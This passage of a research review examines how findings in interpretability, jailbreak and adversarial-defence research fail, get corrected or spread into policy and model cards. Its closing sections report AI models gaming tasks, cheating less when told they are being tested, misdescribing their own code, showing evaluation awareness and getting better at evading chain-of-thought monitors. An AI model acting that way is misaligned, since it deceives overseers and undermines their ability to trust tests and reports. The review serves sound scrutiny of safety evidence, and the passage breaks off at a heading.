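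Larger models do better on this control. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards "yes" in theirs, which agrees with Lindsey's result for Claude. They then tried absurd questions in the same format as the real one. At one of the better settings, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of answers to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report that a different model had been injected, which it had no evidence about, as to report that it had been injected itself, so detection rates from those layers are not evidence of introspection.

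In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the gap between the two questions at the better layers as a sign of direct access to internal states. They later noticed that the question about another model came with a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it reported fewer injections too. They lost confidence in their interpretation and explained why in an appendix.

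Lederman and Mahowald mainly argue that models detect a disturbance without knowing what it is. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model named the right concept much less often. Lindsey kept injecting throughout the answer, so the injection itself may have produced the concept's name in some of Claude's successes.

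Some evidence counts against this view. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped injecting the concept before asking the 32B Qwen model to pick it from a shuffled list of nine. Near the end of the network, the model's predictions were right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about the concept can persist without the model recognising it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

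Singh and colleagues think that even detecting an injection may not show introspection. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the models could choose "text manipulation" as an answer, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues concede that a model could monitor its own states without identifying what had disturbed them, so their result doesn't rule out introspection.

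Part of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. Lederman and Mahowald count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection, while Singh and colleagues require the model to represent something about its own states. For a developer who wants to know what a model is thinking, this distinction matters less than the practical limit that a report of something odd, followed by the answer "apple", is not much use.

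Some researchers avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking where the injection happened. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, report that Llama 3.1 8B, which fails the yes-or-no test, picks the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy. But Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that this task may require little of the model. They trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence among nine from the activations of an OLMo model with random, untrained weights. The probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some of the information is therefore present before training, as with the random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

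Success with injected words may not extend to other internal states either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and that the model could learn to name the state perfectly. Without training, it reported the state more often than in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

### From open models back to Claude

None of these studies strictly replicates Lindsey's result. Like patching, concept injection requires access to the model's activations, which Anthropic does not give its customers. Singh and colleagues state in a footnote that they could not replicate the paper directly for this reason. Lindsey also used unreleased versions of Claude, including some that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Unless a company gives reviewers controlled access, outsiders can only test whether the result generalises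 to other models. Success makes the original result more plausible without checking its 20% figure, while failure may mean either that the original is wrong or that the other model is different.

How much we can learn about Claude from an open model depends on what the two have in common. Trott, who compared attention heads across the Pythia models, lists five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another, and treats a shared function as the minimum.

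Two studies of the mechanism provide evidence on several of these. Macar and colleagues describe "gate" features in Gemma 3 27B that produce the default answer "no", and earlier "evidence carrier" features that respond to an injection and switch the gates off. These features come from transcoders, which replace part of the model with a separately trained approximation, so they may not match what the model computes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads directly in three smaller models from different families. Each model had to say which of ten positions contained an injection, or answer "none". In all three, one group of heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named.

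| Correspondence | What should match | Evidence for introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Similar division of labour in the three models that Zou and colleagues studied |
| Developmental | When the ability appears in training | No reliable yes-or-no detection in the untuned versions of Claude, Gemma or OLMo |
| Positional | Where in the model it is | Best injection layer two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, but a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 405B |
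| Relational | How the components connect | Heads that affect whether to report come before those that select the position, in all three models |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | Little evidence |

The functional match is weaker than it looks, because Zou and colleagues searched each model for heads with the effect they wanted. Random groups of heads of the same size had smaller effects, so the search did find heads that matter. But Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported an injection in 37% of normal trials, so the heads don't make it a reliable detector.

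The similarity in how the ability develops during training is more informative. In OLMo, false alarms dropped to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues repeated this training with the preferences shuffled, the model could barely tell injected from normal trials. Claude's untuned versions also failed at the yes-or-no question, which suggests that the ability to answer it has a similar origin in these models. The similarity doesn't hold for every kind of introspection, since Rubin and colleagues found that an untuned OLMo model could locate an altered sentence with 89.6% accuracy.

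Together, these results make it plausible that Claude also has a mechanism that responds to disturbances and can override a default "no". They don't justify carrying over a success rate or layer number from one model to another. The null result on Llama shows what can go wrong when someone assumes the best layer is in the same place. According to Trott, size, architecture and training data may help predict which models share a mechanism. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size, so the independent researcher could only guess that Llama 3.1 405B was a close match.

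## The Sabre defence and the rarity of retraction

In most of the cases so far, someone other than the original authors found the problem and described it in a separate paper or post. That doesn't correct the original paper, and Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, shows how hard it can be to get even a plain programming error corrected.

### Accuracy figures that could not be right

In *Sabre* (2024), Diallo and Patras proposed cleaning each image before classification by filtering it and then reconstructing it with a neural network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting. Nicholas Carlini, who had by then broken more than thirty published defences, could tell from the paper's figures that something was wrong with the tests. His post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE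 S&P 2024* explains why without requiring any knowledge of how Sabre works.

One of the figures concerns MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Diallo and Patras reported more than 60% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5. But no pixel is further than that from mid-grey:

|x − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1

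The attacker could therefore turn every picture into the same grey square. No defence could then help the classifier tell the pictures apart, and with ten possible digits it would be right about 10% of the time.

In another test, the defended classifier got 83% of images right without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't be higher than accuracy without one. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre had improved accuracy by removing noise from the images. Carlini pointed out that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. Even if their reply explains the 94%, it means the attacks were too weak to measure robustness.

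Reviewers for the same conference had let a similar mistake through a year earlier. A 2023 defence paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time even when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 2.5. A limit of 1 already lets the attacker replace any picture with any other.

### One line of code, three times

Sabre's high scores came from a misused testing technique. Some defences contain a step whose gradient is useless to an attacker. Testers can get around this by running the step as usual but substituting a simpler gradient when they work out how to change the pixels. If the real gradient is good, however, the substitution can ruin the attack. Sabre's test code applied it to the image-cleaning step, where it did not belong. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) removed the substitution by editing one line, and robust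 accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version. It included a component that rounds pixel values, which the paper had not described. In the code that Carlini printed, the amount of rounding depends on how large a change the attacker may make. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, it would round every pixel to 0 or 1, so a black pixel that an attacker brightened to 0.3 would turn black again.

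Rounding also leaves a gradient attack with almost no gradient to follow, because a slight change to a pixel rarely changes the rounded value. This time the attack needed the substitute gradient, and the test code left it out. Carlini added it, again by editing one line, and broke the new version too.

Diallo and Patras then said that the component needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Carlini writes that he got neither the code nor a description of the adjustment, despite emailing them six times in six weeks and then asking the conference's programme chairs for help. He published his findings on 6 May, two weeks before the conference. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent him a new version with far more extensive changes, which the paper did not describe either, and he broke it by disabling one line of code.

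This is Carlini's account of the correspondence, but he printed his first two code changes, so others can check them. He reports that Diallo and Patras left out the missing details for lack of space and didn't consider them fundamental to their method. He objects, rightly it seems, that if the rounding component was unnecessary, Sabre is insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. The most charitable explanation is that the published results came from fuller code than the first release. But readers couldn't have rebuilt the defence from the paper, and no version of the code could achieve 60% accuracy against an attacker who can turn every image grey.

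In November 2025, DBLP, a large computer science bibliography, listed the paper by Diallo and Patras with no correction or retraction notice. A bibliography can miss a notice on the publisher's site, so one may exist, but someone who finds the paper through DBLP gets no warning.

### Two withdrawals, neither an admission of error

Documented withdrawals are hard to find in either field. One is part of a long dispute about AmI (*Attacks Meet Interpretability*), a defence that used interpretability to detect adversarial examples in face recognition. AmI identifies neurons that respond to recognisable features such as eyes and noses. It strengthens these neurons, weakens the others, and rejects an image if this changes the network's output. NeurIPS 2018 accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction for the top 3% of submissions.

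*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) has a one-word abstract, "No." Carlini ignored the defence and made an adversarial example for the ordinary network, checked whether the altered network made the same mistake, and tried again if it didn't. This took a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the resulting images, although it wrongly rejected 9.9% of ordinary ones. The AmI paper had not said how much an attacker could change an image, so Carlini asked its authors. They gave him a limit a third of the usual size, and he kept within it.

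In October 2023, Qian Ma posted a re-test on arXiv, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, which reported that AmI could still detect Carlini's attack with a different setting. Ma withdrew it nine days later, and the arXiv entry gives no reason. Ma probably hadn't changed position, because Ma and Ye (2025) make much the same argument in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

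The setting β controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. Ma and Ye ran the original code on the original data with the default value of 60 and could not reproduce the published detection rates. They then looked for a value of β that would reproduce them.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Re-run with β = 60 | Value of β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
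| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM (repeated gradient steps) | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the original team got its results by adjusting β. The exact matches don't establish this, because anyone who can adjust a setting separately for each figure can usually match it. But the published rates did not reproduce at the default setting, and a defender has to choose β before knowing what the attack will be.

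Ma and Ye's defence of AmI against Carlini's attack is less convincing. They generated new examples with his code and found three that fooled both networks in the same way at the default setting. AmI caught all three when β was set to 5, but by their own counts it then also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the original network had classified correctly, a false alarm rate of 92%. Ma and Ye criticise the 2018 paper for ignoring false alarms, but they don't comment on this rate. Because AmI flags nearly every image at this setting, catching the three attacks doesn't show that it can tell attacks from normal images, so Carlini's conclusion stands.

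The other withdrawal looks like a replacement. AutoAdv is an automated jailbreak that rewrites its requests over several turns of conversation. The first paper about it, since withdrawn from arXiv, reported success rates of up to 86%. A second paper with the same title, *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025), reported up to 95% on a small Llama model in November 2025. arXiv surely has other withdrawn papers, and some may well have been withdrawn because of errors, so these two cases don't show how often authors withdraw a failed result.

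### Which failures call for a retraction

Many findings that later fail do not need to be retracted. One jailbreak that Fang and colleagues rebuilt worked on GPT-4o but failed on GPT-5.1. The original result is still true of GPT-4o, even though it does not hold for the newer model. Similarly, a defence that fails against a stronger attack may not need a retraction if its designers claimed only that it stopped the attacks they had tried.

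Other papers report their measurements correctly but overstate what those measurements show. Yong and colleagues' paper on translation jailbreaks is an example, and a more cautious abstract would fix it.

An error may need only a correction. Cooney and colleagues, for example, found a code discrepancy that affected a deception probe's detection rate but not its AUROC. The error in the Sabre paper, by contrast, removed the evidence for its main claim. The paper is a strong candidate for retraction if a retraction is a notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The repeated fixes to Sabre are not a good reason to wait, since each one defended something other than what the paper describes.

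### Why the original paper usually stays as it was

Critics normally record a failure in a paper of their own, as Tramèr and colleagues did for thirteen defences. Another example is *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which introduced a check on the attacks that designers use to test their defences. The check modifies the classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example, then counts how many of these examples the attack finds. For one published defence, the original attack found 4% of them. The test code had let part of the network keep adjusting to the images during the attack. With an improved test, the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to at most 1%.

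Critics make such errors too. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that the code for an attack on a defence he had co-designed changed images by up to 20 times the permitted amount. He has an obvious interest in the defence, but the size of a change to an image is easy to check. He reported the error in a separate note, so anyone who wants to know whether the defence works has to find the defence paper, the attack paper and the note.

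Conferences are poorly equipped to handle retractions. A journal has a permanent editor who can open an investigation, whereas a conference's programme committee exists mainly to select papers for one year's meeting. The chairs got involved in the Sabre dispute but could not even obtain a description of the missing component. Authors have little reason to request a retraction, and a critic can publish a break without anyone's permission, which is quicker than persuading a publisher to act. Some researchers want conferences to run a separate track for refutations, which would at least give critics a recognised place to publish.

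Preprints have the opposite problem, because authors can replace an arXiv paper whenever they like. ArXiv lists the date of each version but does not require an explanation of what changed. Some authors give one anyway, as Lederman and Mahowald did in their paper on introspection. More often, readers have to compare the versions themselves. Heap and colleagues gave their paper on random networks a more cautious title, but anyone who had already cited the earlier version would not have been told.

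A failed finding can therefore keep circulating long after someone has refuted it. In June 2026, two years after Carlini's paper, a website about conference talks still carried an AI-written review of Diallo and Patras's talk. The review called Sabre "genuinely impactful and well-engineered" and did not mention the breaks. One such page does little harm, but people increasingly learn about papers from automatic summaries, and a summary based only on the original paper will repeat its claims.

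A formal retraction helps only those who read the paper afterwards. In May 2025, a journal in the Nature group published a meta-analysis that concluded that ChatGPT improves students' learning and suggested that governments promote it in education. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". According to the news site GovTech, other works had cited the paper 270 times, and critics had publicly questioned it months before the retraction.

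## From preprint to policy document

Governments also use findings from both fields, and policymakers are less likely than researchers to hear that a finding has failed. The most prominent survey written for them is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Its second full edition, published in February 2026, summarises what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can reduce those risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is meant to inform policy but recommends none. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

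### How long five findings took

The table traces four findings from earlier sections and a fifth, emergent misalignment. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained only to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated topics, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans.

| Finding | Posted | Critique or correction | Peer-reviewed publication | Months from posting to the 2026 International Report |
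|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | September 2023 | January 2025 (*AxBench*) | May 2024 | 29 at most |
| Translation jailbreaks | October 2023 | February 2024 (Souly and colleagues) | May 2024 | 28 at most |
| Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks | June 2024 | July 2024 (Schwinn and Geisler) | December 2024 | 20 at most |
| Deception probes | February 2025 | 2026 (Cooney and colleagues) | Cited as a preprint | 12 |
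| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | – | July 2025 | 12 |

Some of these dates depend on which paper is chosen. The SAE dates are for the paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues. Anthropic published its parallel work on its own website in October 2023, without peer review. *AxBench* was not the first criticism of SAEs, but it is the one that Bengio and colleagues cite. Two teams posted papers on translation jailbreaks in October 2023. Yong and colleagues presented theirs at a workshop that December. The May 2024 date is for Deng and colleagues' *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, which the International Report cites for this kind of attack. The critique column is blank for emergent misalignment because researchers in early follow-up studies mostly investigated when the effect appears and did not dispute it.

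The first three lags are upper limits. These findings predate both the first full edition of January 2025 and the March 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST, the US standards agency, so either document could have cited them sooner. The last two findings came out just after the January 2025 edition, so the next edition, a year later, was the first that could cite them, however important they were. Influence on the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to trace. The code is guidance for companies on matters such as testing and incident reporting, not a survey of research, so a finding could influence it without being cited.

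The four findings with a publication date went quickly from posting to a reviewed conference, in five to eight months. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) cites a range of six months to two years for journals. All four had passed review well before February 2026, so a rule against preprints would not have kept any of them out of the 2026 edition.

Passing review did not mean a finding had survived scrutiny. Schwinn and Geisler broke Circuit Breakers five months before its designers presented it at NeurIPS. A policymaker who waited six months for the conference version would have ended up with a claim that others had already refuted.

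The International Report also uses much newer work. Bengio and colleagues say they drew on evidence published before December 2025, but their reference list includes a few papers posted that December. They cite a November 2025 preprint, among other papers, as evidence that attackers keep finding ways past the best models' safeguards. Critics had about three months to respond before the International Report came out. That would have been long enough for the Circuit Breakers critique, which took one month, but not for the translation critique, which took four, or for *AxBench*, which came 16 months after the SAE paper.

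### How the wording changed

Bengio and colleagues word most of these claims more cautiously than the original papers did. On translation, they write that chatbots are "more likely to take harmful actions" in languages that are rare in their training data. They give no success rate. The critique by Souly and colleagues does not contradict this sentence, since GPT-4 did engage with more requests in Zulu than in English.

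They are less careful in their table of jailbreaks. It shows a request in Swahili for bomb-making instructions, followed by a reply that begins to provide them. In the caption, they say that they made up the replies for illustration and that many current models resist most of these attacks. But Souly and colleagues had questioned whether translated requests get usable instructions, and neither the table nor the main text mentions that such answers are often useless. Someone who skims the table will probably conclude that the instructions are usable.

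Circuit Breakers is only one of several papers cited for the "new algorithms" that researchers have proposed to make models more robust. The same sentence includes the conclusion that modern AI systems "remain persistently vulnerable", which agrees with the re-tests, though none of them are cited there. A policymaker would not be misled about defences in general but could not tell that this one had failed.

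With SAEs, the critique became too broad. In a table of safeguards, Bengio and colleagues describe a family of tools that includes interpretability and mathematical verification. They write that current methods are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice" and cite only *AxBench*. They may be right, but *AxBench* does not establish this, because it did not test mathematical verification. Its results on interpretability were also mixed, since prompting was the best method for steering but not for detecting concepts.

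The positive half of the same entry has a similar problem. It states that these tools let evaluators give stronger assurances of safety, but cites a 2024 preprint that proposes a framework for doing so. A proposal is weak evidence that evaluators can already give such assurances.

Emergent misalignment first appears in a passage about unlearning, which means training a model to lose a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have struggled to make unlearning resist later tampering, and they cite the paper as one of eleven references. The paper is about the broad side effects of narrow training, so it supports the sentence at most indirectly. The sentence does not describe what Betley and colleagues found.

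Bengio and colleagues could not give a full account of deception probes, because Cooney and colleagues published their correction only in 2026, after the cut-off for evidence. Bengio and colleagues call monitoring a model's internal computations a potentially efficient way to detect deception, citing the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but add that current methods "lack robustness and reliability". This general warning was appropriate, but it was based on other research.

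These examples suggest that a survey can be right overall even if its citations are unreliable guides to individual papers. Anyone who wants to use one of these findings in a regulation would still have to read the paper and look for critiques.

### How the International Report selects and marks its sources

The main visible rule is that Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for such a company. This lets readers see when a claim depends on a company's own research. For example, one chart shows how often prompt injection succeeded within ten attempts against models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Its figures come from AI developers and were reported in a preprint and an Anthropic system card, both of which have an asterisk.

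No such mark distinguishes reviewed papers from preprints, so the reader has to look up each reference. Preprints are common. One sentence cites 27 references for the claim that people can get around the best safeguards by using jailbreaks, splitting a harmful task into steps, or modifying the model. At least 20 of them are listed as arXiv preprints.

The share of preprints in the reference list overstates how much of the evidence is unreviewed. One of those 20 is AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. The list gives only the 2024 preprint, but the paper appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2025.

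The asterisk does not cover other interests either. Maksym Andriushchenko, who led one of the chapters, co-wrote the Circuit Breakers paper. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, co-wrote the framework paper cited for stronger safety assurances. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because the people best able to write such a survey have usually done some of the research. The overlap also doesn't consistently favour one side, since Andriushchenko co-wrote one of the cited attack papers. But a reader who sees no asterisk may wrongly assume that the writers have no stake in a source.

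The International Report gets more review than most papers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decide what to change in response to the comments. This process can catch a misleading summary or a missing counterargument, but it is unlikely to catch an error in a paper's code, because reviewing a survey does not involve re-running the experiments it cites.

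### Preprints in public comments and policy research

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before issuing a new regulation, and many commenters cite research. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They extracted the citations with a language model and checked whether each research article had passed peer review by the day of the comment.

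Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. Tran and colleagues call this "nearly evenly split", which slightly overstates the preprint share. The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but they found no significant difference between types of commenter after accounting for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

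The comments cited 921 different preprints, and 401 of these later appeared in a reviewed venue. The other 520 did not necessarily fail review, because many were recent and some researchers never submit a preprint to a journal or conference.

In an exploratory analysis, when businesses cited their own research in comments, 75 of 117 citations (64%) were to preprints, compared with 178 of 462 (39%) for universities. A regulator who reads a company's comment may therefore be relying on research that only the company has checked. But businesses accounted for few of these citations overall, and Tran and colleagues present the pattern as something to study further.

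Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% with a figure from Suh and Byrne (2025), and write that preprint citations in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. That description is wrong, judging by the companion study by Suh and colleagues, which reports very similar growth. Suh and colleagues searched a database of academic publications for "AI" and "policy" and counted how many of the papers cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that they did not examine official policy documents.

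| Region | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The share has risen greatly over the long term, but it fell in all three regions in the last year. For Europe, the paper's text gives 48.1% for 2024, which would be a further rise, but the counts in its table (633 of 1,647 papers) give 38.4%.

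The similarity between 40% and 41.9% is also a coincidence, because Suh and colleagues measure the share of papers that cite a preprint, while Tran and colleagues measure the share of all citations that go to preprints. If ten papers cite 50 works each, and four of them cite one preprint each, the share is 40% by the first method and 0.8% (4 out of 500) by the second. A rise in the first measure may partly reflect longer reference lists.

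The search terms create another problem. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so a search for "AI" and "policy" will find these technical papers as well as papers about regulation. Suh and colleagues describe no step to remove the technical papers. Computer scientists cite preprints heavily, so some of the apparent rise in policy research may be a rise in technical papers.

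Neither study can show that preprints influenced a decision. Suh and colleagues counted citations in academic papers, which policymakers may never read. Tran and colleagues know what commenters sent to agencies, but not whether officials read the cited research, believed it or acted on it. Many of the proposals have not led to a regulation, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments.

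Even a comment that an agency mentions may have had no effect. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Evidence of influence would have to be more specific, such as a requirement that an agency added after a comment and justified with the research the comment cited.

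### Should policymakers wait for review?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Those who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to risks. US administrations of both parties have asked for good evidence in general terms. A 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed agencies to using the best available science. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 and ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Reproducibility alone is a weak standard for interpretability and jailbreak research, since a jailbreak's success rate can be reproducible and still count useless answers as successes.

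Tran and colleagues raise the possibility that calls for evidence are a way to delay regulation. They cite *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, and point to the history of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They add that AI businesses ask for evidence-based policy but supply little evidence themselves. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did.

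This is awkward for the companies but does not show that they are stalling. A company can sincerely want policy to follow the evidence and still write a comment based on its own experience. Counting citations also misses data that a company presents directly. Still, the companies have a conflict of interest, because they control much of the access that outsiders would need to produce better evidence. If regulators wait for that evidence without requiring access, the companies can influence how long the wait lasts.

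The case for waiting is that early claims in these fields have often been wrong or overstated, and policy is harder to revise than a paper. A regulation requiring developers to use a particular defence might remain in force for years after somebody broke that defence. Journalists, companies and other researchers may also treat a claim as settled once a government document repeats it.

But waiting for publication can also keep useful findings out of policy. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, the same month that Betley and colleagues presented emergent misalignment at ICML. If the drafters had accepted only published papers, they could not have used the finding. A delay of five to eight months matters less for an annual survey, as the 2026 edition shows.

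A rule that admits only reviewed papers would also delay corrections. All the dated critiques in the table of five findings first appeared as preprints. The SAE paper had passed review by May 2024, but *AxBench* did not appear at a conference until July 2025, six months after it was posted. During those six months, a policymaker who ignored preprints could have cited the original claim but not this critique. When critics post their results before publishing them, such a rule tends to favour the earlier claim.

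How long policymakers wait before relying on a paper should therefore depend on what it claims. If researchers report that they got past a safeguard, a policymaker can ask someone to try the attack and read the answers, which may take a day. Peer review adds little to such a check. A precise success rate needs more scrutiny, because it depends on how the answers are judged and how many attempts are made. A claim that a defence works needs the most scrutiny, and it is worth waiting until outsiders have seriously tried to break the defence.

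## Safety claims in model cards and system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card or system card that describes the model's abilities, the safety tests the company ran and the steps it took to prevent misuse. Much of the content relies on the methods covered in earlier sections, but the company is writing about its own product, chooses what to include and publishes without peer review.

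New cards also appear quickly. Anthropic published at least four between June and November 2026, so an outsider who needs two months to check a claim will often finish after a newer model is out. The latest of the four, from 9 November, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A safety claim may therefore concern the bare model or the model with its safeguards, and the result of checking it can differ considerably between the two.

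### How often Claude treats a situation as a test

The most prominent interpretability figure in the November card concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic measured this. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then gave it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the internal readouts show no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the awareness is there but has no connection to anything the model does. From 6 upwards, the readouts connect it to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6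 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The share of transcripts in which the model had some awareness of being tested could be well above 43%. That figure excludes the 2 to 5 range, which includes transcripts where the model recognised the test and carried on regardless, as well as those where the evidence is weak. Comparing the models also assumes that the tools and the judge work equally well on all of them, the same assumption that makes jailbreak success rates hard to compare.

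cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes what the model does, in either direction or size. This is a real gap. A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

In an early outside experiment, published two days after the release as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Four days before reporting these results, peralice had published a post about models that often keep cheating when the test is obvious.

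Suppose that awareness affects a share a of an audit's transcripts, and multiplies the rate of bad behaviour in those transcripts by k. Then

observed rate = rate without awareness × (1 − a + a × k)

Peralice's figures give k = 7 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.21. If an audit found bad behaviour in 2% of transcripts and awareness affected 43% of them (a = 0.43), the rate without awareness would be about 3%. If awareness affected every transcript, that rate would be nearly 10%. These audits are hypothetical, and it's doubtful that k carries over, since peralice chose an obvious honeypot and told the model about the benchmark instead of letting it work that out. Still, the difference between 3% and 10% shows why a reader needs both the rate of bad behaviour and the prevalence of awareness, and why ambiguity about that prevalence matters.

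peralice calls the work very tentative and changed the post's title after a comment from another researcher. One detail deserves attention anyway. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model. peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged and at first took them for false alarms, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. The code turned out to contain different numbers from the ones Fable had described.

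Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the 43% measurement, because it requires the model's activations. Repeating peralice's work requires only ordinary access to the model and some money.

Other people can also overstate a card's interpretability results when they retell them. In tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, Anthropic used linear probes for emotions. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* reports that the signal for "desperation" rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task and dropped sharply once it found a way to get credit without solving it. Vellum, a software company, concludes that the model cheats to relieve pressure rather than out of strategic calculation. The pattern alone can't support that conclusion, because a probe that only tracked how badly the task was going would rise and fall in the same way. To tell the two apart, you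 would want to see what the signal does when the model solves the task honestly, and whether changing the activations changes how often it cheats.

### OpenAI reads the reasoning

OpenAI's cards put more weight on another way of looking inside a model, monitoring its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a chapter of about 28 pages on this, which covers ordinary conditions, attempts by the model to evade a monitor, and an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The card's general jailbreak tests take up about two pages.

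The next card came out two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as highlights that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card as it comes out, expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most. Results from some tests don't establish that, and he grants that for now a monitor that sees both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But the change is in the wrong direction for a company that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring.

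### What "no critical jailbreak found" means

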